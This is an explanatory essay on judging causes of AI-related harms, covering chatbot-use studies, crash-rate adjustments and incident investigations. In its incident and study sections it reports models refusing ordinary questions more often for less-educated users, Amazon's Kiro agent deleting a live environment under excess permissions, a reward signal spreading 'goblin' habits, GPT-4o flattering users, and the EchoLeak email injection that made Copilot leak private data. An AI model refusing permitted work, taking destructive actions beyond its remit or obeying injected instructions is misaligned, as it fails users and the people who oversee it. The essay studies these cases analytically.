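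Earlier depression is an obvious candidate, because it makes later depression more likely and may also lead people to chatbots. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, another American survey, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. That survey can't establish which came first either. A study that followed Chinese adolescents over time is more useful. According to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, it found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health.

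What people use AI for also differs between groups. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between frequency of use and depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used AI for companionship had slightly more symptoms, but the link was stronger for writing help and for programming. Students struggling with their coursework might account for this pattern, since they could be both more depressed and more in need of help. Emotional attachment to a chatbot wouldn't explain why the link was stronger for writing help and programming.

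Logs have the same selection problem. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, for instance, includes people whether or not the chatbot contributed to their distress.

### What the randomised trials assigned

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures, whatever their assigned condition.

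The second result is correlational, although readers can easily mistake it for an experimental finding because it comes from a randomised trial. The trial randomly assigned how people talked to the chatbot, but participants chose how much they talked to it, and lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The first result is also limited, because every condition involved a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using one at all is harmful.

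In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning half to stop for 14 days and half for one day. A browser extension blocked access. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.028), and this group also spent time with more people in person. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

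So ordinary AI use probably does make people slightly lonelier, and selection alone can't explain the result. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Dropout also differed between groups. Those who stopped using AI for 14 days could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others, and 14% of them dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the others. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting for the dropouts, but reweighting can't correct for reasons for dropping out that they didn't measure.

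In the trial, the benefit of stopping didn't vary with the time people said they normally spent on AI each day (p = 0.965). If each extra hour with a chatbot made people lonelier, stopping should have helped the heaviest users most. The result therefore suggests that much of the association between heavy use and loneliness arises because lonely people choose to use chatbots more. People who had held an account for longer benefited more, but account age wasn't randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from other users in many ways.

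These results don't necessarily apply to people in distress. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and the trial excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably removed the most dependent users.

Trials of companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship, seem to contradict this trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting a chatbot daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

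These trials compared chatbot use with different alternatives. A chatbot may reduce loneliness when it replaces an evening of watching videos and increase it when it replaces a conversation with a colleague. Isolated people have fewer conversations to replace, so a chatbot could even have the opposite effect on them.

### Changing only the user's profile

A chatbot could also harm vulnerable people by giving them worse answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this in three models that companies have since replaced. They asked each model the same 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, but began with a short biography of the user that varied in education, English proficiency and country.

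Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were all less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or weak English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 hardly refused in either case. Because Claude answered some of these questions correctly for other users, a lack of knowledge can't explain its refusals.

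This design rules out differences in what people ask, but it estimates the effect of a stated biography rather than the effect of being less educated. Language models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that these may be caricatures. Real users seldom introduce themselves this way, though memory features can supply similar information. Like the name-swapping study, the experiment leaves out what users reveal through their own wording, so the gap measured from a company's logs could be smaller or larger than the one in the experiment.

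A profile can also cause failures for reasons unrelated to the person it describes. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested models on recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech hard to understand. Adding a clinical profile of the speaker to the prompt raised the refusal rate of one model, Gemma-4-12B, from 2.4% to about 24%. The refusals were concentrated on short recordings, such as commands to a digital assistant. Instead of transcribing these commands, the model treated them as instructions to itself and declined to carry them out.

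In a log, this would look like discrimination against disabled users, since only their sessions would contain such a profile. An analyst could test that by replacing the profile with irrelevant text of the same length. If refusals stayed high, the clinical content wouldn't be the cause. The paper attributes only one failure pattern directly to that content: models repeated the stutters and repetitions they had been told to expect in the profile.

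### Driver assistance and road type

Driver assistance systems steer and control a car's speed while a person supervises. Drivers use them mostly on motorways, where cars crash less often per mile, so a simple comparison of crash rates makes the systems look safer than they are. Noah Goodall examined Tesla's published figures in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). He has also developed a way to adjust the crash rates of partly automated cars for road type and driver age.

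The adjustment can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a system makes crashes 20% more frequent on every kind of road.

| | Motorways | Other roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of assisted miles | 90% | 10% | |
| Share of unassisted miles | 30% | 70% | |
| Crashes per million assisted miles | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.56 |
| Crashes per million unassisted miles | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Assisted driving has a higher crash rate than unassisted driving when both rates are standardised to the unassisted mix of roads, at 3.72 crashes per million miles compared with 3.1. Without this adjustment, assistance wrongly appears to halve the crash rate.

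That calculation requires separate crash rates for each type of road. If a company publishes only its overall rate, an analyst has to work out how many crashes unassisted drivers would have had on the same mix of roads, and may have to take the mix from another source. A modest error in that mix can reverse the result. With 90% of miles on motorways, unassisted drivers would have had 1.3 crashes per million miles, so the system's 1.56 is 20% worse. If the analyst wrongly assumed 70%, the expected rate would be 1.9 and the system would look 18% safer.

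Driver age matters mainly in comparisons with a national average. That average includes teenagers, who crash more often and seldom own expensive new cars. Comparing the same owners with the system on and off removes most of this difference, but drivers may still switch the system off in bad weather or difficult traffic.

Collision records can instead make driverless cars' software look safer than it would be without a human safety driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that the cars in California's collision reports drove mostly on local roads at low speeds, where collisions tend to be less severe. A safety driver was also on board and had already taken over in 17.9% of the crashes. Crashes that a safety driver prevented don't appear in the reports. The federal figures discussed earlier don't account for road type either, and they include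 minor collisions of a kind that human drivers often don't report.

### Comparing only the crashes

In *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) tried to compare crashes that happened in similar circumstances. They collected data on 2,100 crashes of cars with driver assistance or full automation and 35,113 crashes of ordinary cars. They found 548 pairs with similar characteristics, according to BusinessLIVE's *Study finds self-driving cars are mostly safer than humans* (2024). Automated cars did better in most situations, but worse at dusk and when turning.

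Matching makes the crashes more alike, but the data still include only crashes. They can show which kinds of crash are unusually common among automated cars, but not how often those cars crash. Suppose that in each million miles of similar driving, human drivers have four crashes in daylight and one at dusk, while automated cars have one in daylight and 0.5 at dusk. Automated cars are safer at both times. But a third of their crashes happen at dusk, compared with a fifth for human drivers, so the odds that a crash happened at dusk are twice as high for automated cars. A reader could easily conclude that automated cars are twice as dangerous at dusk, even though they have half as many crashes then.

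The study's supplement acknowledges that the number of crashes per distance travelled is also crucial. Science Media Centre Spain also published the criticism that the study doesn't describe the different systems or what went wrong in each crash in detail. A car braking too late at dusk and a driver no longer paying attention to an assistance system are problems that need different fixes, but they can produce the same entry in a crash table.

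A manufacturer could get a clearer answer by making the system available on a random half of eligible trips and counting every crash in each half, including those after the driver took over. Road type, weather and driver age would then be similar on average in both halves. Crashes are rare, so this would take a very large fleet. At one crash per million miles, reliably detecting a 20% difference would take roughly 400 million miles in each half.

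## Incidents whose first explanation was wrong or disputed

An investigation of a single incident starts from the harm and works back to the cause, whereas a comparison between groups starts from a possible cause and estimates its effect. Lawyers use the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. As with Holland's definition of a causal effect, the investigator can observe what happened but has to infer what would have happened without the factor. In several recent incidents, the first suspected cause turned out to be wrong or is still disputed.

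### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began to complain that its answers were getting worse. By the end of the month, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some speculated that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly changed the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The suspicion was reasonable because a company short of chips has a motive to serve a cheaper model at busy times, and users can't see which model answers them.

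Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) instead attributes the decline to three technical faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with fixes from 4 to 18 September | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation |
| Misconfigured chips | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
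| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 12 September | Badly chosen words on some requests but not others |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased that share. It reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.

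A hypothetical example shows why nobody noticed the problem earlier. Suppose 5% of Claude's answers normally disappoint users, but 20% of answers from the wrong servers do. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the overall share of disappointing answers would rise from 5% to 5.12%, too small a change to spot among ordinary complaints. If 16% did, the share would rise to 7.4%, though about two-thirds of the disappointing answers would have been disappointing on the right server too.

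The routing was also "sticky", meaning that the server that answered one message usually received the follow-ups too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages in one conversation, and 400 of the 50,000 messages go to the wrong server. If each message were routed independently at random, about 330 people would have at least one misrouted message, and most of them would have only one or two. If whole conversations are misrouted instead, eight people get 50 bad answers each and might well conclude that the company has singled them out, while the other 992 notice nothing.

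Heavy users would also be more likely to encounter the fault because they have more conversations. In the same example, someone with ten conversations has a 7.7% chance that at least one goes to the wrong server, compared with 0.8% for someone with one conversation. A log would show the problem concentrated among heavy users, as it would under throttling. The actual routing was only partly sticky, and about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

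A faulty server setting caused the Thai and Chinese characters, though an analyst might first suspect the multilingual text in the training data. A model writes by calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and in the middle of an English sentence a Thai token normally has almost no chance. On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on its servers with TPUs, a type of AI chip made by Google. An optimisation meant to speed up the calculation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely.

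Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services did not have this problem. Those services ran the same models on different servers, so the comparison, much like a replay, points to the servers rather than the training. The corrupted conversations could also mislead anyone who sorts logs by language. Language-detection software might label some of them as Thai, and the failure rate for Thai would then rise because the failure itself had produced the label.

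The compiler fault had two causes. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates for each token. A bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates, but a workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for another problem happened to hide it. In August 2025 the engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the other problem, and this exposed the bug. Neither the bug nor the removal would have done this damage alone, so both pass the but-for test.

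The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so the bug's role in complaints about that model is unconfirmed.

Throttling should make answers worse at busy times, on whichever models are in demand, but these faults started with particular software changes and affected particular models and servers. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, had used Claude through Google's cloud and never noticed a decline, which fits Anthropic's figure of less than 0.0004% of requests misrouted there. The company denies ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check its routing logs, but its explanation is specific enough to make deliberate throttling unlikely. Users were right that quality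 had fallen, and a change in how Anthropic managed server load had accidentally made it worse.

Anthropic also revised its own explanation. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two bugs on 9 September and reported three days later that one of them had also affected another model. The postmortem of 17 September described three bugs. The company's tests had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load balancing.

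### Three product changes in Claude Code

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained about its quality for six weeks, and their symptoms varied widely with when they used it and which features they relied on, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports. The result looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, as if the model itself had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product around the model:

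- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning made the program appear frozen for some users. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, until a fix on 10 April.
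- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the length of the model's messages. It removed this on 20 April.

The deletion bug left the model without the reasons for its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. It affected only people who returned to a session after a long break. An analyst who sorted complaints by working habits might therefore have found that people with many meetings got worse code. That pattern would have been a useful clue to the bug, although the repair did not involve meetings.

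Anthropic believes the same bug explains a seemingly unrelated complaint that usage limits were running out too fast. Claude Code normally saves computation by reusing text it has already processed. Each deletion changed the text, so the system had to process more of it again.

Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because their version of the product differed from the public one. Even when staff tested a public version, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. A clean result in such a test is weak evidence of what users experience, as it is in a replay that lacks the live product's router.

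Anthropic found the harmful instruction by ablation, an experimental form of the but-for test. It removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every session) and measured how performance changed. The instruction told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of testing before the release, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

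Drops of this size are hard to detect. If a model completes 70% of tasks with one prompt and 67% with another, a test needs roughly 3,800 attempts with each prompt to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Testing many lines on many evaluations also produces some drops by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for this drop because two models showed it.

Removing one line at a time can miss causes that work together. If either of two lines is enough to make answers too short, deleting only one changes nothing, so the test shows no effect from either line. Anthropic says its instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the measured drop may not be the same with a different prompt.

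Unlike the faults of 2025, one of these changes was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic knew that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers, chose it for speed and lower usage, and explained the choice in a message inside the product. It also said that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can still be true, because the company changed a default setting rather than the model, but users who suspected a deliberate reduction in quality were closer to the truth than in 2025.

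### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors. The pattern became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a trait of the conversations led researchers to the mechanism behind it.

One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT was called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)).

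OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That argument doesn't rule out other explanations. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more about fantasy games. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might produce a few mentions of goblins even if nothing had gone wrong in training. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so the researchers suspected that training was amplifying it.

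In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers with high scores more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

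Comparing answers to the same task rules out fantasy games as the explanation for the difference in scores. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the reward favoured the creatures themselves. A sharper test would replace "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and score it again. Whatever the result, a reward that gives higher scores to answers with goblins will tend to produce more of them.

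The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from other conversations. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. A change that affects every group can be hard to see when most mentions are concentrated in one. For example, if mentions rose from 78 to 156 per million responses with the prompt and from 1 to 2 without it, the rate would double in both groups, but the increase would be 78 per million with the prompt and only 1 per million without it.

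The suggested route is a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and OpenAI reused some model-written answers as examples for later training. The examples didn't carry the reward's restriction to Nerdy, so the model learned the habit more generally. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

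This also explains why GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. Retiring Nerdy in March 2026 reduced the mentions in GPT-5.4, as we would expect when two-thirds of them came from that personality, but it couldn't remove the pattern GPT-5.5 was already learning from its training examples. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex to suppress GPT-5.5's mentions of the creatures.

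The reward comparison is good evidence for where the habit started, but the evidence for its spread is weaker. Mentions would also have risen in parallel with and without the prompt if some other part of training had encouraged goblins everywhere. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. OpenAI has removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so a decline in later models wouldn't show which change was responsible.

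### The AWS outage of December 2025

When an AI system was in use during an accident, people may assume that it was the cause, and its owner may have reasons to deny it. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, went down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that AI had caused the outage, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

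Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called AI's involvement a coincidence and said that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting.

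These accounts disagree more about what to call the cause than about what happened. In its published replies, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro was involved, and none of the Financial Times's sources dispute that Kiro's operator had too much access. The two sides do disagree about a second AI-related outage, which Amazon says happened outside AWS. Both accounts have weaknesses, since the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro.

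We can test each factor separately by asking whether the outage would have happened without it. The access controls were very likely a cause, as Amazon says, because the outage probably wouldn't have happened without the excess permissions. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes. At least one of them would probably have objected to deleting a live system.

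Whether Kiro's involvement was a coincidence depends on what an engineer with the same permissions would have done instead. If the engineer would also have deleted the environment, it was a coincidence. If the engineer would have chosen a smaller repair, Kiro's decision was also a cause. Amazon's point that any tool could have led to the same problem doesn't settle this, because Kiro's decision may still have caused a problem that could have happened without it.

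Amazon could investigate this with replays. It could give Kiro the same task many times in a copy of the environment, and ask engineers who didn't know about the outage to do the same task. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which Kiro deletes the environment and p₀ the share of engineers who do. If the copy is faithful, the probability that the outage would not have happened with an engineer in Kiro's place is at least

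(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If Kiro deleted the environment in 30% of runs and 2% of engineers did, the lower limit would be (30 − 2) / 30, or 93%. If both did so 30% of the time, the lower limit would be zero and the test would give no reason to blame Kiro.

After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is sensible, since it would also guard against careless engineers. But even if peer review prevents similar outages, that wouldn't show that a lack of review was the only cause of this one.

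Amazon used similar language in March 2026, after its retail website had several outages within a week. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The advice was a but-for cause of the incident unless the engineer would have drawn the same conclusion from the wiki. The outdated page was also a but-for cause if the tool would have given correct advice from a current one.

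### The records an investigator needs

An outsider can't decide between these explanations because Amazon holds the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records would help. It borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes rather than one faulty part. It divides the possible causes into three groups.

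| Factors | Examples | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System: how developers built and configured the agent | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompts, the software around the model | System prompts, documentation, change logs, logs from each software component |
| Contextual: the conditions of the task | An ambiguous request, a tool with too much access, a web page with hidden instructions | User prompts, the information the agent read, tool versions, permissions and error messages |
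| Cognitive: what the agent did wrong | Overlooking information, misunderstanding it, choosing a bad plan, carrying out a plan badly | Reasoning traces, replies and actions |

Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while it works through a task) can help with all three groups, because they may show which instruction or web page the agent was responding to. But Ezell and colleagues warn that the traces don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. They use "cognitive" to describe errors that an observer can see in an agent's behaviour, and don't claim that agents think as people do.

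In the AWS outage, Kiro's default settings and the software that enforces them are system factors, the excess permissions are a contextual factor, and the choice to delete the environment is a cognitive error. An investigator would want Kiro's reasoning, the permissions it had at the time, and the same version of the tool to run again.

The framework generates hypotheses but doesn't test them. For example, labelling Kiro's choice a decision-making error describes what went wrong without explaining why Kiro made that choice. Ezell and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of system factors has gaps. The misconfigured chips that put Thai characters into Claude's answers don't fit any of the four types they name.

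EchoLeak is a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. The surrounding software failed to filter out the email, and the model followed the instructions. Public information doesn't show whether the model misidentified the instructions as the user's or identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. Marking more clearly where each text comes from might prevent the misidentification, but it wouldn't help if the model had already identified the instructions as foreign.

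Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact version of the system and basic information about its tools, while developers keep more sensitive records for investigators who request them. What investigators can get depends on how long developers store these records. Anthropic, for instance, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default at the time, and some business customers had agreements under which it kept nothing. If a fault took six weeks to find, the relevant logs could already have been deleted.

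### The US outages of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departures in the United States for about five hours. The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). Three days before the stop, the agency had expanded SMART, an AI tool that recommends flight schedules, to all 22 of its regions for high-altitude traffic. The timing raised the question of whether AI was involved, according to Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026). The transportation secretary denied a connection, but the homeland security secretary said his department was still investigating whether there was one, according to Blake's *FAA AI Tool Launches Days Before 4,000-Flight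 Ground Stop* (2026).

Timing alone is weak evidence that a change caused an accident. If an agency makes one major change a month, about one accident in ten will happen within three days after a change by chance. An analyst would also need to check what else had changed recently.

Workers had been installing new routers (devices that direct traffic across a network) before the FAA's nationwide ground stop. According to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026), the FAA found that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded its network. Investigators traced the traffic to a radio facility in Arkansas and a radar site in Texas. The network stabilised after the contractor L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites.

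That recovery is the best evidence against SMART as the main cause, because it came after engineers removed a different suspected cause. It is also consistent with where the traffic was. An AI tool that recommends schedules might have added load elsewhere in the network, but nothing reported so far suggests it did.

The recovery doesn't show whether both sites contributed to the overload. If either flood would have overwhelmed the network alone, the but-for test would rule out both as causes, because removing just one would not have prevented the overload. The same can happen with two lines of a prompt. Engineers could find out by switching on one router at a time in a copy of the network.

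On 30 November, L3Harris explained more fully that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The company had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, according to *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026), so installing a new router can't be enough to cause such a failure. But a person familiar with the inquiry told The Washington Post that investigators had not reached a final conclusion (EconoTimes, 2026, *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop*).

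AI may have contributed less directly to some of the other outages that week. Microsoft 365, Chase bank, Apple's online services and the classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) all had problems. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that the cause was rushed repairs to security flaws that AI models had found. The article relies on a newspaper report that cites three anonymous people, and the article's publisher had not verified the claim.

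The suggested path is

AI finds many flaws → organisations install many patches at once → systems fail

and hurried patching is the mediator. The number of patches has certainly grown. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If every patch carries the same small risk of an outage, and AI is responsible for the whole increase, then (1,400 − 170) / 1,400, or 88%, of the outages caused by patches would not have happened with the earlier number. Both assumptions are doubtful, since patches can interact and hurried ones may be riskier. The calculation also can't show that patches caused any particular outage that week.

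Officials said that the outages were not connected, but several organisations could still have rushed out patches for the same reason, even if no outage caused another and no single attacker caused them all. Each outage has to be checked separately. The flight grounding doesn't seem to fit this explanation, because the reported trouble came from a hardware upgrade, not a security patch. Counting it as one more case in a wave of AI-related failures would make the pattern look stronger than it is.

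The result also depends on which alternative is used for comparison. If nobody had found the flaws, there would have been no patches and no resulting outages. If attackers with similar AI tools had found them first, leaving systems unpatched might have done more damage than patching did. If the banks had installed the patches more gradually, they might have avoided some outages without losing much security. A bank deciding how to patch next month needs the comparison with gradual installation, because it can't choose whether AI finds flaws.

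### Several causes and one name

Many conditions can pass the but-for test in the same incident. The AWS outage probably needed both the excess permissions and an agent that chose deletion. There is no general way to divide blame between conditions that are each necessary. If removing either one would have prevented the whole outage, each accounts for 100% of it, and the shares add up to 200%.

Several causes can also produce a failure together when none is necessary or sufficient alone. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's suggestion that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused this in combination. If so, the question of which change was the real cause may have no useful answer.

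People tend to name only one of an incident's causes, usually something unusual or something that somebody should have prevented. Nobody blames oxygen for a house fire, although the fire needed it. The choice is partly a judgement about responsibility, and the parties to an incident have reasons to prefer different causes.

The cause of the flight grounding is disputed. L3Harris blames an incompatibility and has asked a router manufacturer for a software change. HPE, which made one of the devices involved, says its device performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail", according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. HPE also says it isn't the manufacturer L3Harris asked. Funk reports that President Trump blames the age of the air traffic control system, while his transportation secretary has nearly doubled a request for money to replace it. These explanations could all be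 correct, because a device can work as configured and still be incompatible with older equipment. But they place responsibility on different parties, with L3Harris responsible for the configuration, a supplier for the software, and whoever failed to replace the old network for its age.

An engineer can choose among necessary causes by asking which is easiest and safest to change, while a court may ask who had a duty to prevent the harm, and the answers can differ even when everyone agrees on the facts. In the AWS case, peer review may be the best fix, but the company that built the agent could still bear some responsibility for how readily it deletes things. Amazon both built and used the agent, so calling the cause "user error" moves the blame from its product to its staff.

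The choice of which cause to name also affects field data, because many incident databases record a cause for each entry. An internal Amazon document cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the company's meeting about its retail outages, according to Fortune (2026). An analyst counting AI-related outages would get different totals from the two versions, even though the outages were the same. A database that listed every contributing factor, with the evidence for each and the name of whoever supplied it, would let analysts decide for themselves which causes to count.
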